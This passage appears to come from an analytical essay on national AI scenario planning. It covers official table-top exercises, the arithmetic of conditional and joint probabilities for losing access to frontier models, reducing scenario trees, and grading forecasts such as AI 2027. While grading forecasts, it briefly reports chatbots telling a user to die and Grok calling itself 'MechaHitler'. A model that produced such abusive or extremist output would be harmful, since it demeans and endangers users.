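A more serious difficulty is that all four strategies are government choices. If planners use them as branches, they put back the national policy that the UK team deliberately left out. This is fine for comparing strategies, because each branch then shows what one choice would lead to. To test some other policy, planners need branches that the government doesn't control. Will the American supplier keep selling to the country? Will voters accept AI doctors? Will a foreign company buy the country's best AI developer?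 Google's purchase of the British company DeepMind in 2014 looked like a vote of confidence in British AI at the time, but Chatham House now considers it a major strategic loss. (The government could have tried to block the sale, so even this driver is partly a policy choice.)

Cass-Beggs and da Mota (2026) suggest more drivers in *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report on a Canadian workshop. In one of their scenarios, countries adopt AI at very different rates, mainly because of differences in computing power, talent and motivation. Regulation, market structure, cultural attitudes and resistance from firms and workers also play a part. This uneven adoption causes sudden shifts in economic power between countries. A national planner could set each driver high and then low for the home country, and see which drivers change the outcome most.

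This is the best design for a country whose future is uncertain even when the state of AI is known, but it quickly produces too much to read. Five global scenarios with four national branches each make 20 stories, and adding one more driver with two settings makes 40. Planners can avoid this by adding branches only where they would change a decision. If the finance ministry would prepare the same emergency budget whether the country had aligned or hedged, it can treat those two branches as one.

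### Asking officials to respond

In the first three designs, the writers decide what happens in the country, but the fourth is a game in which people who work for the country's government decide how they would respond. In addition to its American games, RAND ran 17 games between October 2025 and February 2026 that took place in Europe or used European scenarios. Players had to come up with both immediate and longer-term responses.

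The clearest national examples are in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing members of the Cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' own government had backed and funded, for large numbers of cyberattacks. The officials could at first put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, but this no longer helped in the second half, when a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download.

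The officials ran into problems that a scenario without national policy could hardly include. They spent time arguing about whether the attacks were a national crisis or a routine problem, because nobody had agreed in advance on what counted as a crisis. They had no reliable way to assess FlowGPT and depended on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had failed to supervise a company it had promoted, and accepting the economic damage. National agencies also lacked a basic assessment of how exposed their power grids and other critical systems were, so the officials couldn't decide which to protect first.

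These findings are valuable because officials know how their government works and what would embarrass its ministers. But Shamir and colleagues mainly report what the three sessions had in common, such as the need for agreed thresholds and independent experts. This is good evidence of shared weaknesses, but it is less useful for working out how a German response would differ from a Dutch one, which is what a national branch should show.

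The starting situation may also fit some countries better than others. France has Mistral, a leading AI developer with substantial government backing, so a French minister might face the dilemma over FlowGPT. The Netherlands is strong in chip-making machines instead. Dutch officials could repeat the exercise with a foreign developer rather than a national one, and with their control over these machines as leverage. If they then made very different decisions, the Netherlands would need its own branch.

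The Canadian workshop was closer to a planning meeting than a game. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and Cabinet, brought about 30 people to Ottawa for a day in March 2025, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies. The organisers had combined five speeds of AI progress, two levels of human control over AI and three possible numbers of leading developers, and from the 30 resulting combinations they chose five scenarios for the participants to discuss.

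Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose these five scenarios to draw attention to neglected dangers. Three involve superintelligence, and in two of those, people can control it. They consider such control highly unlikely if superintelligence arrives soon, but included the two scenarios because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. The set can still be a useful basis for discussion, but a Canadian official couldn't use it to judge what Canada should expect.

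Canada hardly appears in the five stories, which are mostly about the United States, China and AI companies, but it comes up in the policy responses. Avoiding the worst outcomes would probably require cooperation between the governments with authority over the leading AI companies, and Canada can't make the United States and China cooperate. Cass-Beggs and da Mota therefore recommend that other governments start building agreements that the AI powers could join later. Scenarios about AI capabilities alone would not have produced this conclusion, which is useful for a middle power.

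The Canadian report divides policies into "no regrets" actions and "necessary bets", which would mainly help in one scenario. Planners usually carry out the first group and only prepare the second. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think governments may have to start on both immediately, because AI could advance suddenly and the cost is modest compared with what is at stake. Their argument is persuasive for cheap bets, such as drafting an international agreement. But their list also includes stockpiles and citizen defence brigades, and a finance minister would reasonably want to know how likely the scenario was before paying for those.

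A government can use a game to find policies and then test them against scenarios that leave policy out. The officials in the European exercises wanted an agreed threshold for declaring a national crisis. If a ministry set it at a certain number of AI-enabled cyberattacks a month, it would declare a crisis in the UK's Slow Burn scenario when little was wrong, because such attacks are common there but defences generally keep up. A threshold based on damage, such as the number of hospitals forced to close, would avoid that mistake.

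## Errors in combining global and national probabilities

A finance minister who asks how likely a scenario is before paying for stockpiles really needs to know how likely the country is to use them. That depends on the probability of each global scenario and on the probability of the national outcome within it. If the global scenarios form a partition, the rule for combining them is:

P(national outcome) = sum over the global scenarios of P(scenario) × P(national outcome | scenario)

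The same rule produced the overall risk of job losses given at the start. The multiplication is easy, and most mistakes come from using the wrong numbers.

### Losing access to the best models

Take a country that has no company developing the most advanced AI and has to buy it from abroad. Its government wants to know how likely the country is to lose assured access. It defines this as a period of at least 90 days before the end of 2030 in which the country's firms and hospitals can't buy the best models available elsewhere. These figures are invented:

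| AI progress | Futures | Chance of losing access | Loses access | Keeps access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | 20 | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| Moderate | 50 | 20% | 10 | 40 |
| Slow | 30 | 10% | 3 | 27 |
| All | 100 | 23% | 23 | 77 |

The rule gives (20% × 50%) + (50% × 20%) + (30% × 10%) = 23%.

Something similar has already happened, though more briefly. On 12 June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, although its other models stayed available. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government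 standoff*, reports that the government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, while foreign customers had to wait until the end of June.

Two weeks is well short of the 90 days in the definition. A government that wanted such short interruptions to count would need a lower threshold and higher percentages. The order gives some support to the pattern in the table, because officials restricted very capable models that they feared people could misuse, and they would probably worry more if progress were rapid. But one order is too little evidence to tell whether the figure for rapid progress should be 50% or 30%.

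European governments have noticed the risk. In *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, Reiners (2026) thinks the cut-off has made Europe more eager for AI under its own control. In *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, Stanciuc (2026) describes how the US government also decides which NATO allies can use the models most capable of cyberattacks.

### Using a percentage in the wrong place

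A minister who told parliament that the country had a 50% chance of losing access would be quoting a figure that applies only if progress is rapid as if it were the overall risk, as the newspaper did in the job-loss example.

The opposite error is harder to see. If the country's security agency published the 23% without mentioning scenarios, a team planning for rapid progress that used it would expect the country to lose access in 23% of the 20 rapid futures, or 4.6 of them, when the right number is 10.

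Checking the total won't reveal this mistake. If other teams use 23% for moderate and slow progress, they get 11.5 and 6.9 futures, and 4.6 + 11.5 + 6.9 is still 23. The overall risk is right, but the teams' estimates are less than half the true risk under rapid progress and more than twice the true risk under slow progress.

Using the overall probability in every scenario could change what the government does. Suppose a domestic backup service is worth its cost if the chance of losing access is above 30%. A government that uses the overall figure of 23% in every scenario will never build the service. If it used the conditional probabilities, it would build the service once it was confident that progress was rapid. An overall probability can replace a conditional one only if the outcome is equally likely in every scenario, in which case the country hardly needs separate scenarios to study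 that outcome.

### Two countries with one supplier

Two countries' chances of losing access can be multiplied only if the losses are independent, meaning that one country's loss would not change the chance of the other's. Suppose a second country has the same risks as the first, so each has a 50% chance of losing access under rapid progress. If the losses are independent, both countries lose access in a quarter of the 20 rapid futures, or 5. If both buy from the same supplier and one decision cuts them both off, they lose access together in 10 of the 20.

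| Relation between the two countries' losses | Both lose access, out of 20 rapid futures | Both lose access, out of all 100 futures |
|---|---|---|
| Independent within each scenario | 5 | 7.3 |
| Always together | 10 | 23 |

Ignoring the scenarios and multiplying 23% by 23% gives 5.3 futures out of 100. The table's figure of 7.3 is higher because rapid progress raises the risk for both countries at once, so their outcomes are correlated across scenarios even though they are independent within each one.

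A shared supplier links countries' outcomes much more strongly. The order of June 2026 applied to the citizens of every foreign country on the same evening. Another American rule extended licence requirements for advanced computing equipment to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil on 19 November 2026, according to *New AI Export Controls* (2026) by the law firm Dechert. Treating data centre delays in these five countries as independent would badly underestimate the chance of all five happening.

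The best approach is usually to give the common cause its own branch. Suppose that, if progress is rapid, there is a 40% chance that the United States cuts off all foreign customers. If it doesn't, each country still has an independent one-in-six chance of losing access, perhaps after a trade dispute. Each country's risk is then 40% + (60% × 1/6), which is 50% as before. The chance that both lose access is 40% + (60% × 1/36), or about 42%, which is 8.3 of the 20 rapid futures.

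One country's loss of access can also make the other's less likely. If a supplier with too few chips must drop exactly one of the two customers, each country still has a 50% risk, but they never lose access together. The two 50% figures are therefore compatible with anything from 0 to 10 shared losses, and narrowing that range requires an argument about causes.

Governments need the joint figure when they plan to help each other. Two countries might pay for a backup data centre that can serve only one of them at a time. If their losses are independent, the second country needs the centre in half of the rapid futures in which the first does. If one decision cuts both off, they always need the centre at the same time, and it can't serve both. Chatham House suggests this kind of pooling as one strategy for middle powers. It works best among countries that don't all depend on the same foreign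 government.

A single country that hedges with two suppliers faces the same problem. In June 2026, a hospital that had lost Fable could have switched to another American company's model, because the order named only Anthropic's. But Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to the whole industry would in effect stop all new model releases. A second American supplier therefore offers good protection against an order aimed at one company but almost none against an industry-wide order.

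### Countries that shape the global scenario

Most countries can reasonably assume that their decisions don't affect global probabilities, but the United States cannot. A United Nations panel found that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, according to The Indian Express. China had 15% and the rest of the world 10%. An American decision can therefore change the probability of rapid progress worldwide.

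Suppose there is a 25% chance of a US slowdown, such as a law that limits the computing power companies can use to train AI. Without a slowdown, the chance of rapid progress is 25%. With one, it is 5%. The overall chance of rapid progress is then:

(75% × 25%) + (25% × 5%) = 18.75% + 1.25% = 20%

Rapid progress has had this weight throughout the access example. The next table uses 400 futures to keep the numbers whole, and adds invented figures for moderate and slow progress that are consistent with their original weights of 50% and 30%.

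| | Rapid | Moderate | Slow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US slowdown | 5 | 50 | 45 | 100 |
| No US slowdown | 75 | 150 | 75 | 300 |
| All | 80 | 200 | 120 | 400 |
| Share with a slowdown | 6.25% | 25% | 37.5% | 25% |

A slowdown occurs in only 5 of the 80 rapid futures, or 6.25%. A planner who added a US branch to each of the three global scenarios would probably give a slowdown a 25% probability in each. That would put a slowdown in 20 of the 80 rapid futures, four times the correct number. It would also imply that a slowdown is equally likely whatever the pace of AI, which is implausible.

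The branch for the US decision should therefore come before the global scenarios in the tree. Mathematically, the planner could put it afterwards and use the percentages in the bottom row, but hardly anyone could estimate those directly. People can at least argue about how likely a slowdown is and how much it would achieve. An official deciding whether to support a slowdown also needs to see its effect on the pace of AI, which a tree that starts with the pace doesn't show.

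The 5% depends heavily on China. David Sacks, who used to advise Donald Trump on AI, has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that every month counts. If he is right, Chinese companies might soon take the lead and keep progress rapid. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* also puts the gap at about six months, but argues that China couldn't keep up without American help. It says the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, while the UN panel's shares imply only five times. The panel counted only the largest known clusters, which may explain some of the difference.

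Recent events give 80,000 Hours some support. The November rule also restricts overseas data centres that provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a source who thought the restrictions could push the release of GLM-5.5, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, from November into 2027. A person familiar with another developer, Moonshot, said the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. These are anonymous predictions about two companies, and Zhipu is also working with Huawei on systems that use Chinese chips.

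"US slowdown" is too vague a name for a branch, because the effect of a slowdown can depend on export controls. A planner might conclude that a US slowdown would cut the chance of rapid progress to 5% with tight export controls, but only to 15% without them. In the second case, the overall chance of rapid progress would be (75% × 25%) + (25% × 15%), or 22.5%, and a slowdown would occur in a sixth of the rapid futures instead of a sixteenth.

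The same tree shows how an American decision would affect the risk for the country that worries about access. If the decision affects access only by changing the pace of AI, the country's risk is 25% without a slowdown and 17% with one, or 23% on average. But a US government that restricted training might also restrict foreign sales. The country would then need separate risks for the two rows of the table, and these would have to agree with the original figures. For example, if the risk under moderate progress is 20% overall but 40% with a slowdown, it must be about 13% without one.

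Decisions by countries other than the superpowers can also belong at the start of the tree. If the Dutch government stopped ASML from exporting its chip-making machines, AI might advance more slowly everywhere. Dutch decisions about unemployment benefits wouldn't affect global AI progress, so they can stay in a national branch. Planners can sort decisions by asking whether each one would change the global weights of 20%, 50% and 30%.

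### Carrying American estimates to other countries

Much of the research on the economic effects of AI is about the United States. Karger and colleagues, for instance, asked for economic forecasts only for the US. A planner in another country can reuse the probability of rapid AI progress from such a survey, because it is a claim about the whole world. The planner must still estimate how that progress would affect wages or growth in their own country.

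*AI Meets Trade* (2026), by Filippucci, Gal and other economists from the OECD and Harvard, shows how large the differences could be. They estimated how much AI would add to the yearly growth of real income per person over the next ten years. For each industry in each country, they multiplied the productivity gain on tasks that AI helps with (30%, from experiments) by the share of the industry's tasks that AI can help with and by the expected increase in the share of firms using AI. They then put the results into a model of world trade.

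| How fast firms adopt AI | Range of gains across OECD countries, in percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Slowly | 0.03 to 0.4 |
| At a medium pace | 0.1 to 0.95 |
| Quickly | 0.2 to 1.2 |

Mexico and Colombia gain about 0.03 to 0.2 points, depending on the pace of adoption, while the United States, Switzerland and Luxembourg gain 0.4 to 1.2. Mexico's finance ministry could therefore overstate the gain at least sixfold if it used an estimate for the United States.

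Adjusting for the mix of industries would remove only part of the error. In the countries that gain least, AI would raise annual labour productivity growth by about 0.1 percentage points. If they adopted AI as widely as the United States, the increase would be about 0.7 points. Adoption therefore explains most of the gap, and it is also the hardest factor to know. Filippucci and colleagues had to use a statistical model to estimate even current adoption in the Latin American countries.

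Trade connects the countries' gains as well. When other countries adopt AI, a country can import cheaper goods and services, but its own exporters face tougher competition. The economists tested this by assuming, for each country in turn, that it alone did not adopt AI. The median OECD country then gained only about 0.03 points a year, because its losses as an exporter cancelled nearly all the benefit of cheaper imports. The United Kingdom, which sells a lot of financial services, lost about 0.2 points a year from reduced competitiveness.

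These results are a poor estimate of what a country would lose without access to the best models. It could still use older or freely available ones. More importantly, the test assumes that every other country adopts AI. If one American order cut off twenty countries, each would have fewer cheap imports but also fewer rivals with better AI, and the test would have to be rerun to see which mattered more.

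Countries may also learn to use AI from the foreign firms that supply them. In the study's strongest version of this effect, Mexico's gain triples because Mexican firms buy so much from the United States. If the learning is only as strong as past research on patents suggests, the extra gain is small. A planner who believes the strong version would be wrong to treat Mexican and American adoption as independent.

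The study doesn't model AI that matches people at every mental task, and it assumes that the share of people in work stays constant. This limits its use for scenarios of rapid progress, and its figures can't be used for a branch about mass unemployment. It provides much better evidence that an estimate for one country doesn't transfer to another than it does about what will happen in any particular country.

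### Counting a policy twice

Filippucci and colleagues warn against simply adding their estimated gains from AI to existing growth projections, which usually already assume some continued technological progress. For example, a finance ministry might project growth of 1.5% a year and attribute 0.3 percentage points of that to AI. If it then accepts a new estimate that AI will add 0.6 points in total, it should raise its projection to 1.8%. Adding the full 0.6 points would give 2.1% and count the original 0.3 points twice.

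Policies can be counted twice in the same way. The 20% chance of rapid progress already allows for a possible US slowdown, without which it would be 25%. A careful planner who doesn't know this might reduce the chance by one fifth again, to 16%. The planner could just as easily make the opposite mistake and wrongly assume that someone else had already accounted for the slowdown.

| Where the planner counts the US slowdown | Chance of rapid progress |
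|---|---|
| Nowhere | 25% |
| Once, before the global scenarios | 20% |
| Before the global scenarios and again in a US branch | 16% |

Double counting can distort the national estimates too. Suppose that half of the rapid futures have new American export controls, and that the country loses access in 80% of the futures with controls and 20% of those without. The overall risk is then 50%, as before. A colleague later adds a branch to the scenario for export controls, which have a 50% chance and raise the risk by 60 points. The colleague adds 30 points to the 50% and gets 80%, or 16 of the 20 rapid futures, but should have started from 20%, the risk without controls.

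Published scenarios often don't make clear which policies their writers have already counted. The AI Futures Project's earlier forecasts, for example, didn't make clear whether they included government slowdowns. Planners could prevent most of these mistakes by listing every important policy alongside the one place in the tree where they count it.

### Deleting branches without losing their probability

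A tree that gives every policy and every country its own branch soon becomes too big to use. Three speeds of progress, a US slowdown or none, and access lost or kept make 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 endings. Tracking access separately in each of the four years from 2027 to 2030 gives 3 × 2 × 2⁴ = 96 endings. Adding a second country's access in the same years brings the number to 1,536.

*Resilient Grid Hardening against Multiple Hazards* (2026), a paper on protecting power grids, describes two ways to reduce a scenario tree. One starts with an empty tree and repeatedly adds the scenario that most improves the approximation to the full tree. The other starts with the full tree and repeatedly drops the scenario whose removal worsens the approximation least.

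However planners choose scenarios, they have to account for the probability of those they delete. Many people would rescale the rest to 100%, an error that can raise or lower a country's estimated risk. In the access example, the risk of losing access is 23%. If planners drop the slow scenario because it seems too dull, rescaling raises the risk to 20/70, or 29%. If they keep it but delete its smallest branch, the 3 futures in which progress is slow and the country loses access, rescaling lowers the risk to 20/97, or 21%.

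Mathematicians have a better rule. As *Scenario Reduction for Two-Stage Stochastic Mixed-Integer Programs* (2026) explains, Dupačová and colleagues proved in 2003 that once planners have chosen which scenarios to keep, they get the closest match to the original probabilities by giving each deleted scenario's probability to the most similar one they kept:

new probability of a kept scenario = its old probability + the probabilities of all the deleted scenarios closest to it

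The planning method in *S3TS* (2026) uses the same rule. The probabilities still sum to 100%, but the planners have to decide what "similar" means. Suppose they delete the 3 futures with slow progress and lost access. If they treat moderate progress with lost access as the most similar ending, the risk of losing access stays at 23%. If they treat slow progress with access kept as the most similar, the risk falls to 20%. Planners who care about access should choose the first ending, but a program that measured similarity by the speed of AI progress would choose the second.

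Cruder ways of reducing the number of scenarios can remove the risk that the country wanted to study. *Stochastic Constraint Programming* (2009) mentions keeping only a few of the most probable scenarios. In the access example, the two most probable endings are moderate progress with access kept (40 of the 100 futures) and slow progress with access kept (27), so a tree with only these two would show no risk of losing access. The paper's crudest method replaces all the scenarios with a single average one. Here that would be a country that loses 23% of its access, which doesn't happen in any of the futures.

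| What the planners do | Risk of losing access |
|---|---|
| Keep the full tree | 23% |
| Delete slow progress and rescale | 29% |
| Delete slow progress with lost access and rescale | 21% |
| Delete the same branch and give its probability to moderate progress with lost access | 23% |
| Delete the same branch and give its probability to slow progress with access kept | 20% |
| Keep only the two most probable endings | 0% |

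Planners can also start with fewer branches. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, asked experts on AI risk to build simplified trees from questions chosen for how informative they would be. In the access example, learning whether there will be a US slowdown would move the country's estimated risk from 23% to 17% or 25%, an average change of 3 points. Learning the pace of AI would move it to 50%, 20% or 10%, an average change of about 11 points. A planner with room for only one of these questions should ask about the pace, unless the purpose is to advise on the slowdown itself.

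The engineers' rule suits a computer that has to work through thousands of scenarios. People reading a published set need to know what the planners left out; otherwise they can't tell that "moderate progress, access lost: 13%" includes 3 points from slow progress. It is clearer to keep the 10% and add a line such as "slow progress, access lost: 3%, not developed further". If the planners never estimated the risk under slow progress, they can still give a range for the overall risk, as with the power cuts, which here is 20% to 50%.

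Planners should limit both the probability of each branch they delete and the total probability they delete. In a tree with 96 endings, the average ending has a probability of about 1%, so even a rule to ignore anything below 2% could delete most of the tree.

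## What the record of scenarios and conditional forecasts shows

A probability tree can have correct arithmetic and still give a useless answer, because the percentages on its branches are estimates. The most direct way to check them is to compare them with what happened. This has barely begun for AI, since most of the forecasts are about 2030 or later.

The most important claims in a scenario are typically the last that can be checked. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is an example. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, marks as wrong the essay's claim that secret algorithms would give the United States a lasting lead, because the best Chinese models were only about three to six months behind. It lists AGI by 2027 as still "open" and an intelligence explosion in 2027–29 as "pending".

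### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is easier to check than most scenarios because it contains dated numbers. AI Futures Project compared the scenario with the events of 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each quantitative prediction, it estimated a pace of progress, where 100% means that reality kept up with the scenario and 50% means that it moved half as fast. The overall figure was about 65%. AI Futures Project judged most qualitative predictions to be on pace.

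| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Lead of the top US company over the others | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% depends on how the forecasters combined the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. Counting every prediction equally gives an average of 75% and a median of 84%. The forecasters preferred to combine the predictions within each category first, so that computing power wouldn't dominate, and this gives 58% to 66%. They did so because they are mainly unsure what a given amount of computing power will achieve. That reason is sensible, but the choice greatly affects the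 dates they draw from the grade.

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication in April 2025. Dividing those months by the pace gives new dates:

| Pace | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | Spring 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 65% | End of 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 84% | Spring 2027 | Summer 2028 |

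The forecasters published only the middle row. They then moved its date to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

A grade can also fall because the forecasters got the starting point wrong. In April 2025 they estimated how much AI was already speeding up software research, but they lowered that estimate after METR published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI. By the end of the year, they thought the speed-up had reached roughly the level at which the scenario began. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scenario has the speed-up rising from 1.3 to 1.5, and that it really rose from 1.1 to 1.3. The increase is exactly as predicted, but someone who compares the final level with the predicted path will find no progress, because the path started at 1.3. The blog Second Thoughts criticised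 the 65% for resting mainly on benchmarks and data centres, and a reply there from the *AI 2027* side attributed the low score in this category mostly to the changed starting point.

The forecast for the length of coding tasks that AI can complete had a similar problem. Actual progress was 104% as fast as in a typical run of the forecasters' model that matched the scenario, but only 66% as fast as on the graph they published, which contained an error. A strict grader would use the published graph.

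The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions, and the qualitative ones left it plenty of room for judgement. For example, its scenario included the prediction that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023–24, when a Google chatbot told a user to die. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The forecasters list this as a possible counterexample but note that they had excluded behaviour that users provoked, and that this case was partly provoked. They also admit that some of the statements they graded were already true when published. However, they show their data and report the results that went against them, so a reader who disagrees can recalculate the grade.

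### From behind schedule to ahead of it

On 5 November 2026, METR reported on 11 weeks that four of its researchers had spent at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in previous years, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR is right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*.

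The new figure is compatible with the 65%, because it covers one kind of progress at one company in late 2026, while the 65% averages several kinds across the industry in 2025. But the speed-up from AI, which was behind the scenario's pace in the grading of 2025, was ahead of it within a year. thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration only about a 4% chance.

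The evidence is hard to assess from outside. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important data from METR's report, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors. One of the company's founders agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

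All the forecasters at the AI Futures Project now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, mainly because of this report. They define this as the point at which a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Like the Automated Coder, this is hard for an outsider to observe. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, put the chance of reaching it before 2029 at 50%. thezvi thinks the update goes in the right direction but puts the chance of reaching it in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

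The new forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland, one of the forecasters, also calls for an industry-wide pause. If companies follow that advice, the condition won't be met and nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was right.

### Experts who expected too little

The Forecasting Research Institute has found that the experts on its panel tend to underestimate progress on benchmarks. In its earlier 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

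The result surprised both groups badly, but the experts less so. If this were the only evidence, a reader who had trusted the two groups equally should now favour the experts by 8.6 to 2.3, or nearly four to one. Further misses of the same kind would add less evidence than they seem to. If AI in general improves faster than a forecaster expected, forecasts about mathematics, reading and general knowledge will all be too low, so these misses should count as closer to one mistake than three.

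Forecasters can overestimate AI's benchmark scores while underestimating its revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses an AI Digest survey whose respondents predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. The best result was 81%. The same respondents predicted only about half of the revenue that the leading AI companies earned. These opposite errors are a reason not to use a record on benchmarks to correct forecasts of growth or employment, which depend on how people use AI as well as on what it can do.

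The Forecasting Research Institute's figures for AI's importance by 2040 have risen, which suggests that experts do respond to surprises. It will take years to find out whether they have raised their expectations enough.

### Why so few conditional forecasts get a score

If a forecaster says that rapid AI progress would bring a 60% chance of large job losses, and progress turns out to be moderate, the forecast is void and cannot be scored. If rapid progress has a 15% chance, there is an 85% chance that this will happen. Adding forecasts with the same condition doesn't reduce that risk, because a thousand forecasts conditional on rapid progress will either all be scored or all be void. Even ten exercises with independent conditions, each with a 15% chance of being met, have about a 20% chance (0.85^10) of producing no scores.

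Voiding forecasts doesn't reward dishonesty. If the penalty is the square of the error, a forecaster who believes the probability is *q* but states *p* can expect a penalty of

P(condition) × [*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²]

The expected penalty is lowest when *p* equals *q*, however unlikely the condition is. But an unlikely condition reduces the reward for effort. If a forecaster would say 40% without research but reaches a better-founded 60% after a week's research, that work cuts the expected penalty by (0.6 − 0.4)², or 0.04, when the forecast is certain to be scored, but by only 0.006 when the condition has a 15% chance of being met.

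The forecasts that get scored are also unrepresentative, because the conditions that come true are mostly the ones people considered likely. A forecaster can therefore build an excellent record on ordinary futures without showing any understanding of extraordinary ones.

One alternative is to score joint probabilities. A forecast of "rapid progress and large job losses by 2030" can be scored whether or not rapid progress happens. But two forecasters can get the same score while disagreeing about both how likely rapid progress is and how likely it is to cause large job losses. If one gives rapid progress a 20% chance and job losses a 60% chance if it happens, and the other gives 60% and 20%, both put the joint probability at 12%.

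Metaculus asks conditional questions in pairs, one about how likely an outcome is if a condition is met and the other about how likely it is if the condition is not met. Once the condition is settled, the site annuls the question whose condition failed and keeps the other. Each pair therefore produces one score, as long as both the condition and the outcome have clear answers. The difference between the two forecasts, which someone choosing a policy most wants to know, is never tested.

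In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, held a workshop called AI Pathways to combine scenarios with forecasts. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how suddenly AI advanced, whether one developer or many led, and whether companies and countries cooperated. Over two days, professional forecasters and subject experts looked for developments that would push the world towards each scenario, ranked them, and matched about twenty of the most important with policies that the US government or the leading laboratories could adopt. They then made forecasts on related questions.

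In one comparison of policies on AI hardware, the median chances that more than 10 developers would be at the forefront in 2030 were 51% and 68%. To be at the forefront, a developer must have carried out a training run within a factor of ten of the one that produced the first transformative AI. This forecast therefore has a second, less obvious condition, which is that transformative AI exists by 2030.

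About 20 people took part, and each question had only five or six forecasters on average, so one changed answer can move the median a lot. If six people say 30%, 40%, 45%, 57%, 70% and 80%, the median is 51%. If the person who said 40% says 65% instead, the median rises to 61%. That 10-point shift is more than half the gap between the two results. Metaculus described the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience". The forecasts are better evidence that the method can work in two days than of what hardware policies would do.

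### How conditions age

One of the AI Pathways groups wrote a story to accompany its scenario, in which governments agree to pause the most advanced AI. In the story, OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025, terrorists use a model of that standard to blackmail politicians in 2026, and the outcry leads to a treaty. The date for GPT-5 was very close. But the story also puts China at least five years behind, still without a model as good as GPT-4 when the pause begins. Chinese models are now only months behind, so a forecast conditional on this story would be about a world that can no longer happen.

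A condition can also keep the same name but change in meaning. The UK government's 2023 and 2026 scenarios both describe the world in 2030 and score capability from 1 to 5.

| | 2023 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios with a capability score of 1 | AI Disappoints | Slow Burn, Open Frontier |
| AI in those scenarios | Somewhat better than in the early 2020s | Substantially better than in 2026; outperforms experts in software and cybersecurity and writes nearly all code |
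| Scenarios with a capability score of 5 | Two | One |
| Mainly favourable scenarios | None, by design | Augmented Growth, added for balance |

The Government Office for Science warned in the first edition of its scenarios that parts of them might soon become dated, and they did. According to the second edition, the length of software tasks that AI could complete about half the time grew from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or a doubling about every three months.

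The definitions behind other scores have changed less visibly. In 2023 the effects of misuse came under the uncertainty about how people use AI, and "safety" covered whether systems were robust and reflected society's values. In 2026 the Government Office for Science renamed safety "security" and widened it to include how effectively malicious people exploit AI. A scenario in which AI behaves perfectly but criminals use it freely could have scored 5 for safety under the first definition but would score lower for security under the second. The team had good reasons for these changes, but planners can't compare the two sets of scores to find a trend.

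The same goes for probabilities. In this invented example, a forecaster divides up the possibilities for AI in 2030, once in 2023 and again in 2026. (The first row describes the systems of 2026 by what they can do, so that it makes sense for 2023 as well.)

| AI in 2030 | Forecast in 2023 | Forecast in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No better than the systems of 2026 | 25% | 3% |
| Better than that, but ahead of people at only a minority of cognitive tasks | 30% | 37% |
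| Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | 30% | 40% |
| Outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks | 15% | 20% |

If "slow progress" means the first row in 2023 but the first two rows in 2026, its probability rises from 25% to 40%, and the forecaster seems to expect slower progress than before. If it means the first two rows in both years, its probability falls from 55% to 40%. Readers can calculate the 55% only because the forecaster gave probabilities for fixed levels of ability, not just a 25% chance of "slow progress".

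### Whether scenario planning improves decisions

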